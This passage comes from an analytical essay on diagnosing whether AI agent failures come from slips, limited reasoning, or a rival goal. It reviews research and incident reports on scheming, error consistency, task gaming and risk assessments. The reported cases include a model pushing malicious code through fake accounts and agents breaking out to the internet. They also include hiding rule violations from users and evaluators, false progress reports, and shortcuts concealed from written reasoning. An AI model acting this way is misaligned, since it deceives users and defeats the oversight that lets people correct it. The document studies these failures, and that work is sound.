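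Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested motives on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six features should matter to a system pursuing its own ends, such as a conflict between its goal and what the humans want. The other six included clearer instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant material. The two groups explained about equal shares of the variation in unsanctioned behaviour, or acting against norms or human intentions.

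The most relevant feature is whether the unsanctioned action would work. If a system is competently pursuing a different goal, its behavior should depend heavily on this. For example, the system has a reason to delete a message if that would prevent the system's replacement, but not if everyone has already read the message. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this feature had only small effects, which they regard as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But the scenarios often made this information less prominent than threats or conflicts, and the researchers don't know whether the models understood it.

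Goal conflicts had larger and more consistent effects, but these aren't always evidence of a different goal either. When there was no conflict, recent Claude models almost always sent a requested email about buying computer chips. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, even though time was short. That counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but a careful assistant might ask too.

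If bounded reasoning explains the failures, a system with limited attention should fail more often when given more irrelevant material. Adding such material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, but reduced such behaviour in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. Limited attention is therefore at most a partial explanation, and how much it explains varies between developers' models.

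The institute's own summary says the results support the view that earlier incidents were partly due to "genuine misalignment". In the paper, Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious. They avoid the word "misaligned" for the behaviour they measured because other explanations often fit, and they say they have no explicit model of what the systems believed or were trying to achieve. Their caution seems right, because the experiments show which circumstances change the behaviour but leave several possible reasons for the change. A goal conflict could raise the rate because the model has a different goal, because the conflict draws its attention to the opportunity, or because it has more reason to stop and ask.

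## What consistent and scattered errors show

Testing for a rival motive requires someone to think of it first, but running the same task many times and checking whether the failures agree does not. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep reaching the same wrong outcome, while an agent that makes random errors should succeed in some runs or fail in different ways.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that an AI system might go wrong by single-mindedly pursuing a bad goal, but also by undermining itself and pursuing no consistent goal, as people often do.

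### Splitting error into bias and variance

The method is a standard one from statistics. It compares repeated outcomes with the right outcome and splits the average squared error into two parts. Squared bias is the squared distance between the average outcome and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual outcomes from their own average. Hägele and colleagues then calculate variance's share of the total:

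Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the system makes the same errors in every run. The value gets closer to 1 as more of the error comes from differences between runs.

Suppose two models answer the same set of questions many times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Model A always fails the same half of the questions and always passes the rest. Model B fails each question on half its attempts.

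| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On the questions Model A fails, its average score is 0 when it should be 1, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. On the questions it passes, both are 0. Model B averages 0.5 on every question, so its squared bias is 0.25. Each of its scores is 0.5 away from that average, so its variance is also 0.25.

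Model A's perfectly consistent failures aren't yet evidence of a different goal. The questions it fails may all be in Finnish, and it may be unable to read Finnish.

If a model fails a pass/fail question at a rate of q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is 1 − q. For a single question of this kind, the measure therefore adds nothing to the failure rate. It is more useful across many questions, where it shows whether the model fails the same ones each time, and on questions with several possible wrong answers, where it also reflects whether the model repeats the same wrong answer.

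### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models available in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exams in many subjects), real programming problems from SWE-Bench, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and exam questions, they drew three answers after each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance on those questions includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

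On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones.

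The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

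That is a reasonable description of this experiment, but every training example led to the lowest point, so the objective was unambiguous. The experiment can't show which goal a model learns when its training fits more than one, as training in CoinRun did. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variance must come from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

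Averaging several answers made errors more consistent, as expected mathematically. The team collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. Averaging Model B's scores in groups of four reduces its variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Model A gains nothing from averaging. Averaging is also hard to use for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a folder and keeping it can't be averaged.

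### Consistent errors without a different goal

The first version of the paper linked bias to misalignment and variance to something more like an industrial accident. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system can be biased because it lacks an ability, which is different from being disposed to do something else. For example, the small models in the optimizer experiment ended up far from the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for another point.

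Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, and a lack of ability can cause such a tendency. That answer may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what failures will look like, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to make the system more capable or change its goal.

The paper further divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. Hägele and colleagues believed the second part was negligible in their tasks. This seems right, since hardly anyone suspects a model of aiming for the wrong answer when it gets a chemistry question wrong. But it also limits what we can learn from the results about wrong goals.

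Ordinary mistakes can be very consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants in a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tried the question got a confidently wrong result. Ding suggests several causes, including shared misconceptions, memorized rules of thumb and a preference for options in a certain position. Shuffling the options showed that position explained part of the agreement.

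Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models ten times on the effects of real policies. On one group of counter-intuitive cases, taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept making the same errors. When a policy had increased something and the model got it wrong, it usually predicted a decrease rather than no effect. A model trying to mislead people about policy might do the same, but a false common-sense theory is a much simpler explanation.

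Bounded reasoning can also produce consistent errors. An agent that looks two steps ahead will miss a reward four steps away every time.

### Does longer reasoning scatter errors?

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and scattered errors. One commenter on the critique called the finding trivially obvious, arguing that variance's share of the error must rise because harder tasks cause more mistakes, while there is no reason to expect a wrong goal to matter more.

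When a model makes more mistakes, its error-incoherence can rise or fall. Suppose a model always fails the same 10% of easy questions because it lacks some knowledge, and always passes the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0. If the other questions get harder and it fails at random on 20% of its attempts at them, its error-incoherence rises to about 0.51. But if a model fails every question at the same rate, and that rate rises from 10% to 50%, its error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

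Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's samples at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy differed little between the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, because the question and its difficulty are the same in both halves.

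However, longer reasoning may not cause the scatter. A model may reason for longer when it is already uncertain. Some questions may also have one wrong answer that is easy to reach by a short argument and several others that require a long one. Longer attempts at those questions would then contain a wider variety of wrong answers even if reasoning for longer did the model no harm.

Experiments that change the amount of reasoning are better evidence about causes, and they give a different result. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, GPQA errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

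Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing anything else. He measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree. This chance rose with reasoning for both models on all five sets of questions. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%, while the number of distinct answers, right or wrong, fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they failed on different sets of questions with and without it. When Althoubi compared only questions that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, the chance of agreement still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

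| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on in the same model | Wrong answers agreed more often |
| Larger reasoning budget | Errors became slightly more consistent in most models |
| An attempt happened to run longer than others at the same question | Errors became much less consistent |
| Reasoning forced past its natural stopping point | Answers became more varied and less accurate |

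The last row comes from a 2025 experiment by Soumya Suvra Ghosal and co-authors, which Althoubi discusses. Together, the results suggest that a long attempt is often a sign of trouble, and that reasoning itself doesn't scatter errors unless someone extends it too far.

Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from the measures. Let C be the chance that two wrong answers agree. For a multiple-choice question that a model gets wrong at a rate of q, squared error over the options gives

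Error-incoherence = 1 − q(1 + C)/2.

Suppose that without reasoning a model is wrong half the time and C is 0.6, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.6. With reasoning it is wrong 30% of the time and C is 0.75, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.74. The higher C means its wrong answers agree more often, yet by Hägele and colleagues' measure its errors are less consistent, only because it is right more often. Their main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic score instead of squared error, but they report similar patterns with both.

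C is often the more useful number for diagnosing a failure because it describes what the system does when it fails, not how often it fails.

### Larger models and the authors' revisions

The dispute about model size is partly about which experiments to count. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For example, in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors.

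One of those two settings is the optimizer experiment, and the other is a survey from his 2023 essay. Four people listed 60 entities (animals, AI models, well-known people and organizations), five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how coherently they behave. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey measured opinions, and it used "coherent" to mean something like pursuing a single consistent set of goals rather than repeating the same error. For language models on fixed tasks, the evidence doesn't show a reliable effect of size in either direction. Althoubi, Tan and co-authors found in 2025 that errors shared by all of a model's samples became no rarer with scale, and sometimes more common.

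The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote under the critique that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have described their measure more precisely. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* described models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract limits this claim to their failures and replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written in a hurry, and revised it.

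He kept the main conclusion, arguing that the relation between task length and scattered errors is very robust and that more capable systems will take on longer tasks, so their failures should tend to be incoherent. The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. It adds that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem, so the researchers favour more work on reward hacking.

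### Small errors and rare failures

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, doesn't measure how large the error is. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and questions why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because the model would not pursue any goal it wasn't trained for consistently across copies or over time.

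The formula for pass/fail outcomes makes this reply less convincing. If the second figure is the squared bias, these are almost exactly the numbers for any system that fails once in a thousand attempts. A coding agent that deletes a folder in one job out of a thousand has an error-incoherence of 0.999, whether it deletes the folder by accident or picks the job at random and deletes it on purpose. The figure is high because the failure is rare, and only examining the failed runs would show whether they had anything in common.

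At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that this follows from the definition. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thought this was a weak objection because the researchers are interested in highly capable systems. That is a fair defence of their forecast, but it doesn't carry over to diagnosis, where nobody has yet established that the system is capable of the task.

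### Can a steady goal produce scattered failures?

Johnston also argued that scattered errors are evidence against a different goal. A system that is good at achieving things but has the wrong objective has no reason to vary the action that best serves that objective. Its failures should therefore be consistent, like those of the agent that ran past the coin. A system that picked a new objective at random each time would be less stable, and if it also lost track of its objective from one day to the next, it would act erratically and achieve little despite its abilities.

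There are exceptions because, as another commenter pointed out, the best strategy is often random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random, with equal probability, so its moves vary even though its goal stays the same. A system trying to avoid detection might misbehave unpredictably for a similar reason.

A system can also be nearly indifferent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers in almost every sample. It may have failed to work out which it preferred, or it may have given two considerations about equal weight.

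The critique's most serious example is a deceptive schemer, a system that hides a goal of its own until it can act on it safely. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its designers don't want. This is true of tasks where it acts on the hidden goal. But as the critic pointed out in reply to Johnston, a schemer that behaves well whenever it might be under test would make only unintended mistakes there, and those could be as scattered as any other system's. So measuring errors on one set of tasks can't rule out a goal that the system doesn't act on in those tasks.

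Scattered errors may also have several causes at once. A coding agent might lose track of the instruction in some runs, fail to check what the folder contains in others, and value tidiness more than the instruction in a few. Error-incoherence combines these causes in one figure. Repeating the instruction just before the agent chooses its command should reduce the first failure, and a prompt to inspect the folder should reduce the second. If the agent still deletes the folder in some runs, those cases are more likely to involve what it values. However, a reminder can also change how much weight the agent gives the instruction.

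### Repeating the coding agent's jobs

Suppose the developer who lost the folder in ten of a hundred jobs restores every project to its starting point and runs each job another 30 times. If slips caused the losses, every job should fail in about 10% of its runs. The error would be 0.1 and the variance 0.09, giving an error-incoherence of 0.9. If the agent deletes large folders on purpose, the same ten jobs should fail every time, giving an error-incoherence of 0. The result would also be 0 if the agent lost track of instructions in every long session and those ten jobs were the long ones.

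So the repetition separates slips well from the other two explanations, even for a single job, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. An agent with a 10% slip rate would almost never delete the folder in all 30 runs, and an agent competently seeking disk space would very rarely delete it in only 15, unless it had some reason to vary its behaviour.

Fifteen deletions would still be compatible with bounded reasoning. If the agent's effective memory varies from run to run, a session near the limit will exceed it in only some runs. Such mixed results are common. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5% of model-task combinations on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools, had both successes and failures. On the paper's interpretation, the models could do those tasks but not consistently.

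An agent's actions can help explain an outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the actions that lead to them. If the coding agent loses the folder in every run by typing the same mistaken path, a fixed error is a good explanation. If it uses a different command each time and the folder is always gone, deletion looks more like the agent's goal. Even then, the agent may have that goal because it has forgotten the instruction to keep the folder, so the developer still needs to test whether it can remember an instruction through a session of that length.

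## Reaching a diagnosis in a particular case

The developer can test for slips, forgetting and a rival goal in one set of jobs. Suppose it runs 60 jobs in three groups of 20. In the first group, the sessions are short and the folder is locked, as in the earlier capability test, so the agent should keep the folder whether it has the intended goal or only wants to free disk space. In the second, the sessions are also short, but the folder is large and unlocked, so an agent that wants disk space should delete it. In the third, the sessions are long and the folder is locked. The developer leaves out long sessions with large unlocked folders because a forgetful agent and a space-seeking one would both lose folders there.

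Before running anything, the developer writes down how often the agent should keep the folder under each explanation. The rates and results here are invented:

| Jobs | Slips | Another goal | Bounded reasoning | Kept, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, locked folder | 85% | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| Short session, large unlocked folder | 85% | 5% | 95% | 18 |
| Long session, locked folder | 85% | 95% | 60% | 12 |

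If an explanation implies a rate r for a group, and the agent keeps the folder in k of the 20 jobs, the log-likelihood for that group is

k ln r + (20 − k) ln(1 − r).

The totals across the three groups are −28.8 for slips, −82.6 for another goal and −24.3 for bounded reasoning, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. This rules out another goal. The gap between bounded reasoning and slips is 4.49, and e^4.49 is about 89, so the results favour bounded reasoning over slips by about 89 to 1.

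Most of the support for bounded reasoning over slips comes from the long sessions, which alone favour it by 39 to 1. The unlocked folders slightly favour slips, because the agent lost two of them and bounded reasoning implied it would lose only one.

The odds hardly depend on the slip rate the developer wrote down. Even at 18%, the rate that best fits these results, the odds against slips are 69 to 1. The predicted rate for long sessions matters a lot. If the developer had written 30% instead of 60%, the odds in favor of bounded reasoning would be less than 2 to 1. So it isn't enough to say that long sessions are harder. Ideally the developer would first estimate the rate from another memory task.

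The calculation also treats the 60 jobs as independent. If each group consisted of five projects run four times each, and runs of the same project tended to turn out the same way, there might be only a quarter as much evidence, and 89 to 1 would shrink to about 3 to 1.

The best of the three explanations can still fit the data poorly. Suppose the agent had kept the folder in 19, 10 and 12 jobs. The evidence would then favor slips over bounded reasoning by about 180 to 1. But an agent with a 15% slip rate would keep ten or fewer folders out of 20 only about once in 4,000 tries. A more sensible reading is that this agent has both a weak memory and some preference for free disk space, a combination that was not among the three explanations.

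### When the error rate is free

Suppose the agent keeps the folder in 19, 2 and 19 jobs. With the rates in the table, another goal scores −14.9, slips −44.4 and bounded reasoning −68.6. These scores strongly favor another goal, but someone who thinks the agent has the intended goal can reject the table's rates. They might say that a large folder of old test data looks so much like clutter that the agent gets this kind of job wrong 90% of the time. With that error rate, chosen to fit, the intended goal scores −6.50 on the 20 unlocked jobs, slightly better than the rival goal's −6.91. This is an example of the trade between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

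Part of the advantage comes from picking 90% after seeing the results. One way to correct for this is to average the likelihood over every error rate from 0 to 100%, treating them as equally probable beforehand. The intended goal then scores −8.29, and the rival goal leads by about 4 to 1, which is weak support for an alarming conclusion.

A separate measurement of capability changes this. Suppose the developer runs the same kind of job but explicitly tells the agent to use the command that leaves the test data in place, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time. If we take 5% as its error rate when pursuing the intended goal, the incompetence explanation scores −54.0 on the original 20 jobs. The rival goal is now favored by odds of roughly 10²⁰ to 1.

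Those odds are not credible, because they hold only if the test measured the ability the original jobs required. If there is a 1% chance that it didn't, and any error rate is possible in that case, the odds fall to about 400 to 1. With a 10% chance, they fall to about 40 to 1. Running more jobs of the same kind would then add almost no evidence, so the developer should use the time to check the capability test.

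When the answer is spelled out, the agent no longer has to work out what the developer wants. An agent that can run the right command may still have misread the original request, and tests with clarified instructions are meant to isolate that possibility.

### Prior probabilities and the cost of being wrong

The developer still has to combine the odds from the test with how plausible each explanation was beforehand. If the developer initially thought the rival goal was 50 times less likely than the intended one, the 4 to 1 odds from behaviour alone leave the rival goal about 13 to 1 against. The 400 to 1 odds that include the capability test make it 8 to 1 in favour.

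It's hard to say where the starting odds should come from, because the rates of past incidents vary enormously with the circumstances. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet. These spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. In another set of tests, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

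AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in the other incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Even a perfect count would give only the rate of failures. The developer needs to know what share of failures come from another goal, which nobody can count without first diagnosing them.

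In practice, people fall back on their general view of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely seen the recent incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they propose a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Such disagreement can persist even after a good test. Suppose two people agree that the test result is 40 times as likely if the system was pursuing a rival goal as if it was failing at the intended one. If one started at even odds and the other at 100 to 1 against a rival goal, the first ends at 40 to 1 for it and the second at 2.5 to 1 against it.

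The most probable explanation also isn't always the one to act on. Suppose slips have a probability of 10%, and the developer must choose a repair. The cost of each repair, including any folders the agent still loses afterwards, might look like this:

| Repair | Cost if slips | Cost if another goal | Cost if bounded reasoning | Expected cost, another goal at 10% | Expected cost, another goal at 20% |
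|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second check | 1 | 20 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Retrain the goal and restrict the agent | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Add memory and planning time | 8 | 50 | 1 | 6.6 | 11.5 |

The 50 reflects the warning from Ngo and colleagues that a more capable agent can pursue a wrong goal more effectively. If the probability of another goal is 10%, adding memory has the lowest expected cost of the repairs. At 20%, it has the highest and retraining has the lowest, even though bounded reasoning is still by far the most likely cause, at 70%. If the developer could learn the true cause before choosing a repair, the expected cost would fall from 9.0 to 1.8, so a conclusive test would be worth up to 7.2.

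How much each kind of mistake matters depends on who is making the diagnosis. Someone watching for early signs of danger will accept many false alarms, while someone who wants to publish a claim that a model has its own goals should accept very few. Studies of real failures also have to set a threshold for attributing a failure to a different goal.

### How field studies sort failures

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched conversations that users had shared on X for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. A report counts only if it scores at least 5 out of 9 on a rubric that requires clear evidence. This excludes doubtful reports as well as ordinary errors, so the mundane explanation is the default.

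The threshold still lets some mundane errors through, however. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes misalignment without concealment, and the paper's definition of misalignment covers a single action against the user's intentions or a company's policy. Deleting a folder by mistake could fit that definition. The rule also misses the agents that matter most, because users don't post about deception they never notice.

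Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold, so growing public interest seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But people may also have given their agents more and longer jobs, which would increase incidents even if the agents' goals and error rates stayed the same.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish more explicitly between "unintended behaviours" and general mistakes by agents that operate a computer. An agent makes a general mistake if it understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save because it misjudged where the button was. A failure counts as an unintended behaviour only if it is unsafe, arises from a harmless request, and shows coordinated effort towards the harmful outcome. They look for that effort in the agent's written reasoning,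 which they call an imperfect proxy.

The main example from Jones and colleagues shows how hard this distinction is to apply. A user asks for an account with limited privileges on a server. The agent changes the security settings for the whole machine, because a subtle ambiguity in the request led it to think the task required this. Jones and colleagues class this as a failure of goal alignment, since the agent made the change deliberately. They also say they exclude errors that better capabilities would fix. But reading an ambiguous request correctly is a capability, and an agent that was better at it might have left the settings alone. In the terms used here, this looks like a competent attempt at a misunderstood task.

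The rule would miss deliberate harm that an agent never wrote about, and a wrong goal pursued too clumsily for the agent's actions to look coordinated. It would also miss harmless departures from the user's wishes, which could be the first sign of a different goal.

The study's rates can't serve as prior probabilities. The method found harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of its starting scenarios for operating-system tasks, but only by repeatedly rewording requests, using feedback from earlier attempts, until the model did something harmful. This is a good way to find failures, but it is very little help in estimating how often they happen.

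*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* uses a much broader rule, counting a failure as misalignment when the developer visibly objects to it in the conversation. Faulty code qualifies, and accounts for 17.82% of the 16,118 episodes. The rule excludes failures that the developer doesn't notice, or silently handles by discarding the work or fixing it by hand. An agent that deleted a folder and successfully hid it would therefore not be counted as misaligned.

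The study does try to identify causes, but its checks show how difficult this is from a log. Two human experts agreed on the cause in 65 of 100 sampled episodes, and the language model that labelled the full set matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time. The most common form of misalignment, breaking a rule the developer had stated, makes up 38.33% of episodes, and the study attributes 73.68% of those to a "failure to follow instructions". That label more or less repeats what happened, since it would fit an agent that forgot the rule, misapplied it or gave something else priority. Another 4.91% come from an agent's default habit overriding an explicit preference, which is closer to a rival goal, though some of those agents were relying on outdated knowledge.

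Misalignment in the data became less common overall, while broken rules and false progress reports grew as a share of it. We would expect this if better models made fewer mistakes but kept the same wrong goals. The share could also have grown only because other kinds of misalignment became rarer. If 40 of 100 episodes are broken rules and improvements in coding remove 20 of the others, the share of broken rules rises from 40% to 50% while their number stays at 40.

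The three rules would sort the coding agent's failures quite differently:

| What the agent does | Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistypes a path and deletes the folder; the developer complains | Probably not counted | General mistake | Misalignment |
| Writes out a plan to delete the folder and hides the deletion; the developer never notices | Not counted, because nobody posts it | Unintended behaviour | Not counted |
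| Deletes the folder deliberately, with nothing about it in its reasoning; the developer complains | Counted only if someone posts it with enough evidence | Probably a general mistake | Misalignment |

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales: how deceptive the agent was, and how far it knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended. These grades preserve more information than a yes-or-no rule would. Grading an incident on the second scale still requires a diagnosis, because an agent that misunderstood its limits would score low even if it took the same action as one that knowingly exceeded them.

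### One incident with several explanations

The AISI tests left much room for doubt about the diagnosis, even though investigators had full transcripts. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

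Slips can't explain five wrong steps in a row. If each had a 10% chance of occurring by accident, all five would occur once in 100,000 attempts, and they would also have to serve the same plan. But this coordination doesn't show whether the agent had a bad goal or a false belief. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might do the same things. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given, so either case would count as an alignment failure.

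The other incidents, in which the models had internet access by mistake, led to a public argument about this distinction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach other people's systems but not why they broke into them, and in the letter Anthropic conflated the two questions.

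In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a security failure and two alignment issues: a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is hard to fit into any scheme that separates beliefs from goals, because the agent's false belief is a product of what it wants. The agent concludes that nothing around it is real because that conclusion permits what it was going to do anyway.

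One possible test is to give the agent some tasks that are easier if it treats its surroundings as a simulation, and others that are easier if it treats them as real. An agent that is just bad at telling the difference should make similar errors in both kinds of task. If it errs mainly toward whichever belief makes the task easier, its reasoning is probably motivated.

Other dispositions also fit the three explanations poorly. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, connects task gaming with overconfidence, such as when a model is asked about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. It suggests that both may come from a general tendency to bluff. If so, an agent that falsely reports finishing a job might have no particular goal in doing so. The post also allows for a different common cause, such as the developer's priorities in training.

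Even when a problem seems to be fixed, its cause may remain unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have realized they were being tested. To tell which, investigators would need cases in which the newer models show no sign of suspecting a test. They usually look for such signs in the models' written reasoning.

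### Written reasoning as evidence

If a model's reasoning includes a plan to break a rule and the model then breaks it, the plan is some of the best available evidence of intent. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that Gemini 3 recognized the rule about the currency tool in its reasoning, recognized that it could comply by safely refusing, and broke the rule anyway. Forgetting the rule is therefore an unlikely cause, and so is inability, because refusing takes hardly any skill.

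The model also hid the violation from the user and discussed hiding it. Ambiguous instructions may explain some of the violations, but they explain the hiding less well, because a model that believed it had complied would have had nothing to hide. According to the post, the model also thought about what an evaluator could see, which it would have had little reason to do if it was just leaving a messy detail out of its answer.

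Silence about a plan in an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than a stated plan, and how weak depends on the agent's training. Suppose the reasoning mentions the plan in 90% of cases where the agent deletes a folder on purpose, and never when it deletes one by accident. Silence is then 10 times as likely with an accidental deletion as with a deliberate one. If the reasoning mentions the plan in only 60% of deliberate deletions, silence is just 2.5 times as likely with an accident.

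Training can cause such a shift without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working well. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

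An investigator should check whether training ever rewarded or punished a model's reasoning before treating a log that shows no sign of another goal as evidence that the model wasn't pursuing one. Such training is a problem for the rule that Jones and colleagues use, because they would count fewer "unintended behaviours" and more "general mistakes" even though the model's actions might not have changed.

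Reasoning can also make an agent look more competent than it is. The four-in-a-row players in Chen and colleagues' study gave long analyses, and an observer who believed those analyses might have mistaken a short-sighted error for a deliberate choice.

Written reasoning is probably most useful for suggesting explanations that experiments can then test. If the agent writes that the folder is clutter, the developer can add a note that the tests need the folder and see whether the agent keeps it. If the agent writes nothing, the developer can still run the 60 jobs, because the result depends on what the agent does to the folder.

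### When limited capability carries the conclusion

Sometimes nobody can reach a diagnosis, but people must still decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's assessment of its own models and METR's reply show how an argument about capability can replace one about goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. It claims first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

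Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the evidence of alignment. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

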